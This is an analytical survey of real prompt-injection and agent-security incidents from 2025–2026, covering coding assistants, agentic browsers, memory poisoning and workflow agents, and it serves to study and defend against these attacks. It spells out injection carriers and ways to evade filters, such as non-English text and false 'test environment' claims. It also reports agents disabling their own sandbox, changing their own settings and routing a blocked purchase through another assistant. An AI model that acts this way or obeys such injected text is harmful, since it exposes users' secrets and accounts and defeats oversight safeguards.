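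The researchers posted an issue on the public Pacman repository that asked for more information about the project's author. The user then asked Claude 4 Opus, in the Claude Desktop application, to look at the open issues. Claude read the malicious issue, opened the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request on the Pacman repository. The pull request was public and revealed the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. Invariant had set up these repositories for the test and reported no real victims.

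Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so the attack depends on the user having chosen to allow them all. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, the researchers only suspected that this was common.

Willison (2025) recognised his "lethal trifecta" in the attack described in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, where a single connector supplied the private data, the untrusted text and a way to send the data out. Blocking outside web addresses would not have helped, because the data never left GitHub but moved from a private part of the site to a public one.

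The task needed only permission to read the issues of one repository, and everything else was excess, in the terms of the worked example. Invariant recommends limiting the agent to the repositories it needs. It also proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule its own commercial software can enforce. Either measure would have stopped this leak, but the one-repository rule would also block legitimate work, such as updating a library and then the program that uses it.

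### Malware that called the assistants on the machine

The Nx attack began with an older kind of injection. On 21 August 2025 the Nx developers added an automatic check of pull-request titles to their repository. The check inserted each title into a shell command without making it safe, so any commands in a title would run. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* records that security researcher Adnan Khan publicly pointed out the flaw the same evening. The Nx team removed the check the next day, but it remained on an outdated branch. Two days later an attacker sent a pull request to that branch.

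*S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's account for the Nx team, describes how the attacker then stole the team's npm publishing token, a theft that involved no language model. The commands in the pull request title gave the attacker a token with permission to change the repository. The attacker used it to start the team's publishing process with an altered script, which copied the npm token.

On 26 August the attacker used the npm token to publish malicious versions of several Nx packages, which stayed available for four hours. Strumpflohner reports about six million installations of the packages a week, while Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025), in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, give 4.6 million weekly downloads. Both figures describe Nx's normal use, not the number of victims.

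A script in the packages ran as soon as a developer installed them. It looked for Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon's q, which are assistants that run in a terminal, and told any it found to search the disk for sensitive files. Snyk, a security company, reports that the script started the assistants with options that disabled their safeguards. Vendors provide these options so that developers can leave an agent unattended, but any program that runs under the developer's account can use them too.

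The malware gave the assistant its instructions directly, in the user's place, so this was not indirect prompt injection. The assistant gave the attacker no new rights, because the malware already ran as the developer and could open the same files. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* compares the method to "living off the land", in which attackers use trusted programs that are already on a computer. An assistant can search for anything that looks like a secret, without a fixed list of file names, and its activity may look like ordinary work.

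The malware also collected credentials by conventional means. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025), it targeted cryptocurrency wallets, .env files and SSH keys, and copied GitHub tokens and npm configuration files. It ran only on Linux and macOS. It then created public repositories in the victims' GitHub accounts and published what it had found there. Later, an attacker appears to have used the leaked GitHub tokens to make some victims' private repositories public.

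### An issue title that reached Cline's users

The attack on Cline, an open-source coding assistant, came through a language model. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an AI agent to sort new issues on their GitHub repository. The agent ran Claude on a build server and had access to a command line. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue.

Khan, who had warned about Nx, found the flaw within days. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, explains how an issue could lead to control of Cline's releases:

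1. The attacker opens an issue whose title tells the agent to install a package before it continues.
2. The agent installs the package, and the package's script runs on the build server.
3. The script fills the repository's cache, a store of files that saves time in later builds, with more than ten gigabytes of junk. GitHub then deletes the older files, and the script puts altered copies in their place.
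4. At about two in the morning, UTC, the job that publishes Cline's nightly test version loads the altered files. They copy the tokens that the job uses for publishing.
5. The attacker uses a token to publish a new version of Cline.

The maintainers had restricted the agent's GitHub token, and the only secret it could reach directly was a key for Anthropic's service. The restriction did not cover the cache, which every job on the main branch could read and write. The agent therefore had no permission to publish anything, but it could change files that a job with more permissions would later run. The tokens used to publish the test version could also publish the regular one.

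Khan tested the injection on a copy of the repository, where it worked every time. He did not carry out the attack on Cline itself. He reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, tried several more times to contact the company and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the issue-sorting agent the same day.

Someone else had used the technique before Khan published his article. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026), whose attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot appear above, describes recovering a deleted issue with a prompt injection in its title. The issue was dated 28 January, twelve days before Khan's article, and an unknown user had apparently copied the technique from his public test repository. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) presents the attack as following Khan's disclosure by eight days, but only the release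 of the altered package came then.

Cline replaced its publishing tokens after the disclosure but deleted the wrong npm token, so the stolen one remained valid. On 17 February someone used it to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program, which was available for roughly eight hours, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*. It installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on users' computers, but the Cline program itself was identical to the previous release.

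Bargury concluded that the attacker was probably a bug hunter demonstrating the flaw, because the chosen package was harmless and the user had earlier been active on another company's test repository. Cline confirmed the unauthorised release, but Bargury could not recover the scripts that the issue had called, so the link between the injected title and the stolen token is inferred from the sequence of events and traces in Cline's build records. Khan had seen several nightly builds fail between 31 January and 3 February in a way that suggested altered cache files.

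### How the harm reaches other people

A developer who installed Cline's command-line program that morning might never have seen the issue. What ran on that developer's computer depended on Cline's permissions and how carefully its maintainers handled their tokens. The harm was small because the attacker chose to install OpenClaw. A malicious release could have searched each computer for secrets, as the Nx packages did. The editor extension, which had more than five million installations, was unaffected because Cline had revoked the extension's tokens in time.

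Package compromises can also start from an individual developer's machine. Suppose that a developer who installed the malicious Nx version also maintained a small npm package and kept a token for publishing it in the npm configuration file. The malware copied that file. The attacker could then have released a malicious version of the package and collected the tokens of the developers who used it, some of whom would maintain packages too. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud automated this process. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings From Recent Npm Supply Chain Compromises* (2025) counts more than 500 compromised packages in three incidents, including Nx.

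An estimate of the risk from a coding assistant must include the risk to people who install its user's software. Limiting the assistant's access to personal files does not protect those people if the assistant can still reach a publishing token or alter a build.

The repairs at Nx and the advice to Cline addressed this part of the chain. Nx stopped using a stored npm token and now requires a person to confirm each release with a second factor. Khan advised Cline to remove the command line and file-writing tools from the issue-sorting agent, keep shared caches out of release jobs and publish test versions under a separate identity. An agent that sorts issues only needs to read them and perhaps post a reply. With only those rights, Cline's agent might have posted a bad reply, but it could not have installed the attacker's package.

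A coding assistant's own code is also an attractive target. In July 2025 someone tried to alter the code of Amazon's Q Developer extension for VS Code through a known flaw in two open-source repositories. Amazon told Fortune (2025) that it had dealt with the attempt and that no customer resources were affected.

### Browsers built into coding tools

Many coding tools now contain a browser so the agent can preview a web application or read documentation. On 29 October 2026, the company Forever Security published flaws in the browsers of five of these tools and named the pattern EMBRACE. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* lists three rules that ordinary browsers enforce: a page cannot run commands on the computer, a local file cannot read other files, and only the browser controls what the address bar shows. Each of the five tools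 broke one of these rules.

| Tool | What a page could do | Reported by Forever | Position at the end of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Pass a hidden command to the agent | 10 September | Fix on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | Display a false address | No report needed | Fix on 13 October |
| Codex | Read any file on the computer | 27 July | No fix |
| VS Code | Read any file on the computer | 10 September | No fix; Microsoft declined the report |
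| Claude Desktop | Read any file on the computer | 23 July | Anthropic declined the report but accepted a similar one |

The file-reading attack starts with a project that looks like a financial report. The developer asks the assistant to set it up, and the assistant follows the README and offers a link to a page in the project. When the developer clicks the link, code in the page reads files elsewhere on the disk and sends them out. VS Code and Claude Desktop limited a local page to its project folder but did not apply that limit to web workers, which are background scripts a page can start. Codex had no such limit. On Forever's test machine, the attack found SSH keys, .env files and npm tokens.

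This attack can work without compromising the assistant. The assistant does what the user asked, and the page's code carries out the attack. A model that ignored every malicious instruction could still offer the link, so the browser's developers have to fix the problem.

In Cursor, a page showed a harmless-looking button and passed the agent a hidden command, which the developer had to approve by pressing Enter once. Cursor's sandbox, which restricts what commands can do, blocked the first attempt. The agent then turned the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. Like Copilot's approval setting, the sandbox offered little protection while the agent could disable it. The attack did not always work, and its success depended on the model.

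A flaw in Copilot could have helped someone steal a password. Forever's page displayed GitHub's sign-in address above a fake form, and Copilot passed the same wrong address to its agent. GitHub found and fixed the flaw before Forever reported it.

Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* that OpenAI never answered Forever but told The Register, a technology news site, that it knew of the problem and was working on a solution. He found no matching fix in the release notes for VS Code on 28 October or Codex on 29 October. He notes that Forever sells monitoring software for AI agents, so its report also serves as advertising, but he says the technical details are well documented.

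Neither Forever nor Anthropic had told the public whether Claude Desktop was still vulnerable. The report that Anthropic accepted came from another company, Noma Security. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* says that Anthropic fixed the flaw Noma reported in version 1.30096.1. Noma had bypassed an earlier fix with a web worker, which Forever's attack also used, so the new version probably blocks both attacks.

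### What it means to trust a folder

Microsoft and Anthropic both declined Forever's reports on the grounds that the developer had already agreed to trust the project folder. Coding tools prompt for this agreement before they work fully in a project. VS Code calls the feature Workspace Trust.

This answer is partly persuasive, because a trusted project can usually run code on the computer anyway, through its installation scripts or build tasks. An attacker who gets a developer to trust and install a malicious project may not need a browser flaw to read the developer's keys.

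But the answer does not explain why VS Code and Claude Desktop restrict a local page to its project folder. The restriction would serve no purpose if trusting a project meant giving it access to the whole disk. It suggests that the developers of both tools intended a boundary inside trusted projects, and the web worker crossed it. Anthropic also accepted Noma's report a day after Forever's, which makes the first refusal hard to defend.

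Gal Weizman, who wrote Forever's report, told Help Net Security that a coding tool is unusable in a project the user does not trust, so everyone clicks "Trust". He offered no figures, but the choice is difficult to make well because the tool asks before the developer has had a chance to examine the project. Weizman advises teams that use Codex or VS Code to review the folders they have trusted and check the web pages inside them. Cornelißen suggests opening such pages in an ordinary browser, which restricts them much more.

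A folder's contents can also change after the user has trusted it. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports a real attempted attack that Forever found on a customer's computer. Someone had planted a file named AGENTS.md, the usual name for a file of instructions to coding agents, to make Codex install a malicious npm package. Forever's software blocked the attempt, but nobody knew how the file had arrived.

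Codex follows such a file only in a folder it trusts, and it trusts the Downloads folder once the user has worked there. A website can save a file to that folder without asking. The agent refused a short request to install the package, but in more than 90 percent of attempts in Forever's tests, it obeyed a long planted file that looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. It first changed its own settings and then installed the package. Those settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session ran the attacker's command, whichever project the user opened.

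## Browser agents in signed-in sessions, 2025 and 2026

While a coding assistant gets most of its rights from one computer, a browser agent gets its rights from every website where its user is signed in. For many people, those sites include their email, bank, employer and shops.

Several companies released agents in 2025 that act in a user's signed-in browser sessions. Perplexity, an AI search company, built a browser called Comet, and OpenAI followed in October with ChatGPT Atlas. Google and Microsoft added agents to Chrome and Edge, and Anthropic offered one as a Chrome extension.

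### A Reddit comment and a one-time password

In August 2025 the browser company Brave published an attack on Comet that began with a Reddit comment. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib explain that the comment hid its instructions behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it. The user only had to open the page and press Comet's summary button. Comet passed the page's text to its model without separating it from the user's request.

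Following the instructions, the agent opened the user's Perplexity account page and read their email address. It then went to a variant of Perplexity's web address that counted as a different domain, which avoided the existing sign-in. There it began a new sign-in with the user's email address, and Perplexity emailed a one-time password. The agent read the password in Gmail, where the user was already signed in, and posted it with the email address in a reply to the original Reddit comment. Anyone who read the reply in time could take over the Perplexity account.

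Each website worked as its owner intended. Perplexity sent the password to the right mailbox, Gmail showed the message to the mailbox's owner, and Reddit published a comment from one of its users. The attacker did not need a server to receive the data. To summarize the page, the agent needed only the right to read one Reddit discussion, so the rest of the authority it used was excess.

Brave reported the flaw in Perplexity's Comet browser on 25 July, and Perplexity released an incomplete fix two days later. A test on 13 August suggested that a further repair had worked. Brave published its account a week later, then found that Perplexity had still not fully stopped this kind of attack. Brave was developing an agent for its own browser at the time, so it was describing a competitor's product. Its evidence is a single demonstration, with no measure of how often the attack worked. Brave's *Unseeable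 prompt injections in screenshots* (2025), published in October, described another way to attack Comet and a similar flaw in a smaller browser, Fellou.

### The same-origin policy

Browsers have long used a rule called the same-origin policy to keep websites apart. Under this policy, a script (a small program that a website sends to the browser) may read or change only pages from its own origin, meaning the same protocol, host name and port number. If a user has their bank's page open in one tab and a hostile page in another, the hostile page's script cannot read the user's balance or steal the bank's cookies. The rule still applies if the hostile page displays the bank's page inside itself, in a frame.

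The University of Washington dates the policy to 1995. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist there, recalls that in the 1990s just visiting a bad website could expose a user to attack, and says people can now safely visit almost any site.

The same-origin policy restricts scripts but leaves the user free to move information. A person may copy an account number from the bank's page and paste it into another site, and the browser allows this because the person has chosen to do it. An agent with the user's access can likewise read the bank's page, keep the text in its context and later type it into a hostile page. The hostile page doesn't need a script that can reach the bank, because its visible or hidden text has the same effect if the agent obeys it. In tests without an attacker, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026, *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*) found that agents can also move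 data between sites by accident.

### Forged requests

The same-origin policy limits what a page can read from another site more strictly than what it can send there. A hostile page can make the browser submit a form to a customer's bank, such as a transfer order. If the browser attaches the bank's cookie, the bank receives what looks like a request from a signed-in customer. Security researchers call this cross-site request forgery. The browser is a confused deputy, since it adds the customer's authority to a request that the hostile page composed.

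Websites and browsers have three usual defences. The bank can put a secret value, or token, in each genuine form and reject any request without it. The hostile page cannot supply the token because the same-origin policy stops it from reading the bank's form. The bank can also mark its cookie so that the browser leaves it out of requests started by other sites. Finally, it can check a header in which the browser names the site that started the request.

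These defences all look for requests that come from another site, but the agent's request comes from the bank's own page. The agent opens that page, fills in the form and presses the button. The form includes the token, the browser attaches the cookie, and the header names the bank, so the bank cannot tell this request from one the customer made.

An agent can also read a site's reply, pass it on to the attacker and choose its next step accordingly, which ordinary request forgery does not allow. A hostile page that forges a bank transfer cannot read the bank's reply, so the attacker has to plan every step in advance. The attack on Comet depended on reading replies, because the agent needed a password that did not exist when the attacker wrote the comment.

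### Flows into and out of the agent's context

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, by the security company Trail of Bits, reports attacks on several browsers. It does not name them because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure. It divides the system into four zones between which trust should be limited: the agent's chat context, the outside servers that run the model, the websites the user visits, and the rest of the internet. Each website is also a separate zone with its own private data. Each of the agent's tools moves data between zones, and Trail of Bits sorts the dangerous movements into four classes.

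| Class | Movement | Example from the tests |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Untrusted text enters the chat context | A document makes the agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon |
| CTX_IN | Private data moves from a website into the context | The agent loads a page with the user's cookies and reads a name from it |
| REV_CTX_IN | Data from the context changes the user's state on a website or in the browser | The agent opens a sign-in link and logs the user in to the attacker's account |
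| CTX_OUT | Data moves from the context to the outside | The agent opens an address that contains the user's name |

INJECTION, CTX_IN and CTX_OUT correspond closely to the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, and the attack on Comet combined all three. REV_CTX_IN covers harm that doesn't require a leak. For example, a user who is unknowingly signed in to the attacker's account may enter confidential information there, or an agent could fill the user's browsing history with visits to illegal sites.

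Trail of Bits found that the models' guardrails were not a real obstacle. Some products restricted the sites an agent could contact, but the researchers sent data out through approved ones. In one test, the agent put the data into a made-up subdomain of an approved site, and anyone watching the network's unencrypted DNS lookups could read it. In another, the agent added the data to a Google search with terms unusual enough for the attacker to spot in Google's statistics for site owners. Some leaks did not require a signed-in account. In one case, the agent searched for nearby restaurants, inferred the user's city from the results and sent it out.

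One attack took place entirely within Instagram. The researchers sent the user a direct message containing instructions for the agent, and the user then asked the agent to summarise their latest messages. The agent collected contact names or parts of other conversations and passed them on, in one version through Instagram's chat. The hostile message and the private ones shared an origin, so the same-origin policy did not separate them. An agent that fully obeyed the policy could still leak data this way on any site that shows users text from strangers.

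Trail of Bits adds that many agentic browsers use versions of Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security patches. An attacker could take control of the browser itself by directing the agent to a page that exploits an unpatched flaw.

### Seven browsers tested in early 2026

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven named products in late January and early February 2026. They assumed that prompt injection would sometimes succeed and examined whether the browser would still isolate websites from each other.

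The researchers tested what browser agents could read by building pages about an invented person called Alice. The main page said that she liked cats, and a frame inside it said that she liked horses. They then asked each agent which animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the frame. They tested frames from the same site and from another site. They also put koalas on a page in a second tab to test whether the agent could read across tabs, and used a cookie that changed cows to pigs to test whether it saw the page as the signed-in user did. Every agent saw the personalised version, although Atlas in Agent Mode did so only after the researchers switched it to its "logged in" setting.

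| Agent | Read a frame from another site | Read a tab from another site | Read a masked password | Typed at the user's request | Typed what the page asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | No | With permission | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes, if logged in | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | No | Yes, in Auto Browse mode | No |
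| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copilot in Edge | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

In the table, "yes" means the agent did something at least once, and "no" means it failed in at least three further attempts, each in a new chat. The table therefore shows what the researchers observed, not how often it happens. It also does not distinguish agents that lack an ability from agents whose models declined to use it.

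Firefox sent its model only the text of the outer page, and only after the user pressed a button, so an injected instruction could not make the model read a frame it had never received. Claude, Gemini and Comet also received frames from other sites and could type into pages. Their models' guardrails kept them from following the test page's instructions, even though the user had asked them to do what the page said. A cleverer instruction might have overcome those guardrails, but the researchers did not try to write one.

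These designs were still unsettled. Copilot, for example, ignored every frame, even those from the same site, but read tabs from other sites without asking. It could not type into a page, which removed the most direct way to send out what it had read.

### The proof of concept on Atlas and the vendors' replies

The researchers completed an attack only on Atlas in Agent Mode. Their hostile page displayed a page from another site in a frame and contained an instruction for the agent. When the user asked for a summary, Atlas summarised both pages and typed the result into a form on the hostile page. The form then submitted itself to the attacker's server.

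This version has limited use against a real bank, because many sensitive sites block other sites from displaying them in frames, and browsers restrict the cookies that framed pages receive. The researchers therefore also tested the reverse, in which a hostile frame took content from the page around it. Those protections do not stop this attack. Many pages contain third-party frames, such as advertisements, so an advertisement beside someone's webmail could in principle obtain the mail.

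Claude for Chrome could also run its own JavaScript in any page or frame, which the other agents could not do. In a demonstration, text in a frame asked Claude to change the surrounding page, and Claude did so after the user confirmed. The researchers had no injection that worked without this confirmation. Roesner and Kohlbrenner still advise users to be particularly cautious with Claude for Chrome because of this ability.

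The researchers gave all seven vendors more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent responses that the researchers called thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. Perplexity had not replied when the researchers finished the paper, but later declined the report too, according to the University of Washington. Anthropic and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, did not respond. Microsoft, whose browser was one of the more restricted in the tests, helped fund the work through gifts.

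OpenAI's objection to the evidence is fair. The researchers used a simplified injection on pages they had built themselves, so their results do not show how likely Atlas was to follow a hostile page's instructions in normal use. But the objection does not address their main finding, which was that if the model followed the injected instructions, nothing else in Atlas stopped data from moving between the two sites. In addition, researchers at Zenity reported a working attack on Atlas to OpenAI in January 2026, the month the Washington tests began.

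### PleaseFix and the reach beyond websites

Zenity, whose co-founder Michael Bargury demonstrated attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2024, published its first results on attacks against agentic browsers in March 2026. It named this family of attacks PleaseFix after ClickFix, a trick in which a fake error message persuades a person to run a harmful command. In PleaseFix, the attacker deceives the agent instead of the person.

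Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* describes two attacks on Comet. Both could start from a normal-looking calendar invitation. When the user asked Comet to accept it, hidden instructions in the invitation sent the agent to the attacker's website, which contained more instructions. In the first attack, the agent opened files on the user's computer and sent their contents out, while the user received the answer they expected. A normal web page cannot read local files, but the agent could open them in the browser as the user could.

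The second attack used the browser extension of 1Password, a password manager. If the user had unlocked the extension, the agent could reveal individual passwords or help the attacker take over the whole account. The extension makes passwords available to the person using the browser, and the agent was acting as that person, so neither outcome required a flaw in 1Password's encryption. According to Zenity, 1Password confirmed that the root cause was in Perplexity's browser.

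Perplexity changed Comet before Zenity published *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, which describes the change as a hard block on addresses that point to local files. Zenity says its researchers bypassed the block twice, by writing the address in another form and by adding a misleading ending. EchoLeak exploited a similar weakness in Microsoft's link filter. The Decoder reports that some fixes from Perplexity and 1Password were optional, so users with the default settings remained exposed.

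Zenity later extended the work to localhost, the address where programs on a computer serve web pages only to that computer. Developers often leave these pages without a password because outsiders cannot reach them, but an agent in the browser can. Comet opened them freely, and the blocks in Gemini in Chrome and Copilot in Edge failed. Zenity used Comet to gain a command line on the test machine through a locally installed chat program, and used Copilot to corrupt a database through its administration page. Attackers can therefore reach a developer's shell through a browser agent as well as through a coding assistant.

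### WhatsApp, Amazon and Gmail

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Zenity presented attacks on agents from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* reports more than twenty security issues in total.

In the first demonstration on Atlas, a user asked the agent to sign them up for a newsletter through a link on the social network X. The linked page told the agent to open WhatsApp Web, where the user was signed in, and send every contact a message asking them to sign up too. The contacts' own agents might then have spread the message further. WhatsApp's encryption remained intact, because the messages came from the user's own session.

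The researchers avoided English to get past OpenAI's safeguards, since Atlas's filters screened only for English-language threats. They also told the agent that it was in a test environment with invented WhatsApp users. Most importantly, they presented the hostile steps as part of the sign-up the user had asked for, a method Zenity calls intent collision. Checking whether each action serves the user's request is less reliable when the attacker helps define what the request involves.

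In the second demonstration, Atlas put a tablet in the shopping cart of a signed-in Amazon account and added a delivery address. OpenAI's safeguards stopped it from completing the purchase. Atlas then asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did. Rufus received a plain request that appeared to come from a signed-in customer, and the researchers did not have to inject any instructions into Rufus.

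OpenAI's restriction applied only to Atlas's own actions. The Amazon session still allowed purchases, so any other program that accepts requests in that session can make them. OpenAI cannot anticipate every such program, and Amazon cannot see that OpenAI has forbidden the purchase. Amazon could check purchases more reliably by requiring something the agent cannot supply, such as a confirmation on the customer's phone.

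The attack on Anthropic's extension, which Zenity calls Claude in Chrome, used invisible text in an email. According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, a request to summarise recent mail was enough to trigger it. Claude's safety measures should have blocked a plainly malicious script, so the researchers had Claude load a seemingly harmless software package from their server. The package contained the attacker's code, which ran with the user's cookies.

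The code copied the user's Gmail messages and shared every file in their Google Drive with the attacker. The researchers also took over Slack and X accounts by requesting a sign-in code or password reset and having the agent watch Gmail for the code. Brave had demonstrated this step a year earlier. An agent with such access could just as easily approve a stranger's request to open a file. According to Zenity, the attack worked even when Claude was set to ask before acting.

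Zenity had reported these findings to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026, and Anthropic classed them as "informative". In August, SecurityWeek described the flaws in both products as unpatched. OpenAI told reporters that it had strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in the year, so it is unclear whether the demonstrated attacks still worked. The researchers considered Atlas the best protected of the products they tested.

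Bargury told Wired that such flaws undo two decades of browser security. This is true of what the agent can do, but the rest of the browser works as before. A hostile script still cannot read the bank's page, and a user who never starts the agent keeps the old protection. Zenity sells security products for AI agents, and its results are demonstrations without success rates or known victims. They show that injections worked against Comet and Claude for Chrome, two of the products in which Roesner and Kohlbrenner had found only the preconditions.

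### Which products remain

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would combine Atlas, the ChatGPT application and Codex in one desktop program, and it closed Atlas on 9 August, days after the Black Hat presentation. Users can now browse with ChatGPT in that program or through a Chrome extension. OpenAI says that the protections it developed for Atlas also cover browsing in the new program. The published attacks targeted Atlas, and it is unclear whether they still work in the new program.

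Of the seven products in the Washington study, Atlas is the only one known to have shut down, but the others have changed too. Gemini gained the ability to type into pages during the tests, and Perplexity restricted Comet's access to files. The February results for these products describe versions that most users have since replaced. Zenity later reported findings on the same products, so the general design, an agent inside the user's own browser, has outlasted the versions that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested.

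### Poisoned memory

An attack through a web page normally ends when the user closes the page or starts a new conversation, but it can last longer if the agent stores something from the page. ZombieAgent used ChatGPT's memory feature in this way. Browser agents offer more places to store false information, including saved chats, notes about visited pages and browser history.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a 2026 study of two agent systems, divides the attack into two events. First, the agent reads hostile content during an ordinary task and writes some of it to memory. In a later session, a related question leads the agent to retrieve the stored text and act on it. The study measures each event separately because the attack fails unless both occur.

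Its example is a document about office networks that says employees normally re-enter their passwords on a certain website to stay connected. The agent stores this as company policy and may later repeat it to an employee whose connection has failed. The document contains no instructions for the agent, so a filter that looks for instructions would not catch it.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that an agent can easily lose track of where information came from. When they asked Comet what animals Alice liked, it combined facts from pages on different sites into one list. A hostile site could have added an animal. A fake bank website with a false telephone number would be more serious. The agent may recognise the site as fraudulent during the visit, but when the user asks for the bank's number weeks later, it may recall the number without the warning. Roesner told the University of Washington that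 agents probably mix sources in this way when they revise and compress their memories.

*Bad Memory* (2026) tested two agent systems with four models and found that a model could refuse a malicious instruction and still leave it in memory, where a later session or a weaker model might follow it. Some agents cleaned their memory files or added security rules after an attack, but others moved the risky instruction to a more trusted place. *MemHarmBench* (2026) also tests for this kind of delayed effect after the original hostile content is gone.

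A stored instruction also gives the attacker a new attempt in every session, whereas a web page that the user visits once gives only one. If an agent obeys a stored instruction in one session out of fifty, and the sessions are independent, the chance that it has obeyed at least once exceeds one half after 35 sessions.

Zenity found a way to plant false memories without using the agent's memory feature. After one click by the user or the agent, a website could use a 16-year-old browser feature to add invented entries to the browser's history. Agents that later read the history treated the entries as facts about the user. In Zenity's demonstrations, Gemini deleted running servers in the user's Amazon cloud account, and Atlas gave the attacker access to a private GitHub repository. The entries remain until the user clears the history, which few people do.

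### The user's profile or a separate browser

OpenAI's earlier agents, Operator and ChatGPT Agent, worked in a browser on a remote computer. Zenity Labs' *Exploring the Risks of ChatGPT’s Atlas Browser* describes the move into the user's own browser as Atlas's main change. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) presents the move as a benefit, because the agent can work with the same context and data as the user, but acknowledges that it also makes the agent a more valuable target. iTnews' *Researchers find vulnerabilities in OpenAI's Atlas agentic browser* reports that OpenAI also advised companies not to use Atlas with regulated, confidential or production data.

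Users and vendors can separate the agent from the user's accounts, from the user's computer, or from both.

| Where the agent browses | What a hostile page may reach through it | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| User's own browser, signed in | Every signed-in account, the conversation and, in some products, local files and services | Nothing |
| User's own computer, signed out | The conversation and, in some products, local files and services | Tasks that need an account |
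| Remote browser, signed in to one site | That account and the conversation | Tasks that combine accounts; the user must sign in again |
| Remote browser, signed out | The conversation | Tasks that need an account or a local file |

Signing out would have stopped the attack on Comet at Gmail and the attack on Atlas at WhatsApp. Signing out alone would not have protected the local files in PleaseFix or the pages on localhost, because access to them doesn't depend on a website's cookies. A remote browser protects those too. In Chrome, Google limits an agent to "origin sets" of relevant sites. Google says that without such limits, a compromised agent could in effect bypass the separation between sites, and that the harm could be severe in a local browser.

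Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in an isolated browser that cannot use the user's cookies, history or stored data. Under its classification, this keeps private data out of the context and stops the agent from changing the user's accounts. Isolation also removes much of the convenience, because people want these agents to shop, book and write messages for them. The user could sign in again inside the isolated browser for a particular task, which would limit the damage to one account, but the Instagram attack needed access to only one account.

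The task in Brave's demonstration was to summarize a public page, which requires no account. Chaikin and Sahib argue that browsers should separate powerful agent functions from ordinary browsing so that users don't enter agent mode by accident. Atlas's "logged in" setting was persistent, so a user who turned it on for one purchase would still be signed in when they next asked for a summary.

No arrangement in the table protects the conversation. If the user has told the agent about an illness or pasted in a contract, a malicious page may get the agent to include that text in a web request. Isolation also fails if the agent's memory is shared between sessions. Most of the products that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested saved conversations to the user's account with the vendor. A false telephone number that the agent reads in a signed-out browser can therefore reappear when the user later asks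 it to contact their bank.

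## Workflow agents that run on stored credentials, 2025 and 2026

A browser agent usually starts when its user asks for something, and the user may be watching the screen. Business platforms also let staff build agents that start automatically. Two of the largest platforms are Salesforce, which holds companies' customer records, and ServiceNow, which handles their internal support requests. A set time, a form submitted on a public website or an incoming email can trigger the agent. Often nobody is signed in when it runs, so it relies on credentials that someone stored in advance.

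### Whose rights the agent uses

A platform can give a workflow agent access in three ways. The agent can use the rights of the requester, the person whose question or click started the run, or those of the builder, the employee who designed the workflow and connected it to their own accounts. It can also run on a service account.

Siu and colleagues show the danger with a salary database. An employee asks an agent to list everyone's salary. She has no access to the database, but the agent does, because it performs administrative tasks there. If *R* is the set of permitted pairs, so that (*a*, *b*) ∈ *R* means that *a* may access *b*, a confused deputy attack occurs when the agent opens the database although

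(employee, database) ∉ *R* and (agent, database) ∈ *R*

An agent that runs with the requester's rights can open only what that employee can. If a payroll manager built the agent and it runs with the manager's rights, employees who can start it but cannot open the payroll database themselves may be able to reach the data through the agent. A service account has the same weakness and often has access to more data. An agent that answers questions for payroll, sales and legal from one account needs access to all three departments' files, so an employee in one department may be able to reach the files of the other two.

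Siu and colleagues classify this attack as a failure of source authorization, their requirement that instructions come from an authenticated source. But the employee is authenticated, so a platform that checked only the source would let her request through. The platform also has to check whether her own permissions cover the data she asks for.

Companies have good reasons to use builders' rights and service accounts. A scheduled job has no requester, and a customer who fills in a web form has no account in the company's systems. Sometimes a company also wants the agent to share some information from records the requester cannot open, such as the average salary in each department. The condition holds in that case too, so meeting it does not prove an attack, but it does show where a platform needs a further check. That check can be hard to design. If ten people earn 50,000 on average, and the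 remaining nine average 49,000 after one leaves, anyone who asked both times can work out that the person who left earned 10 × 50,000 − 9 × 49,000 = 59,000.

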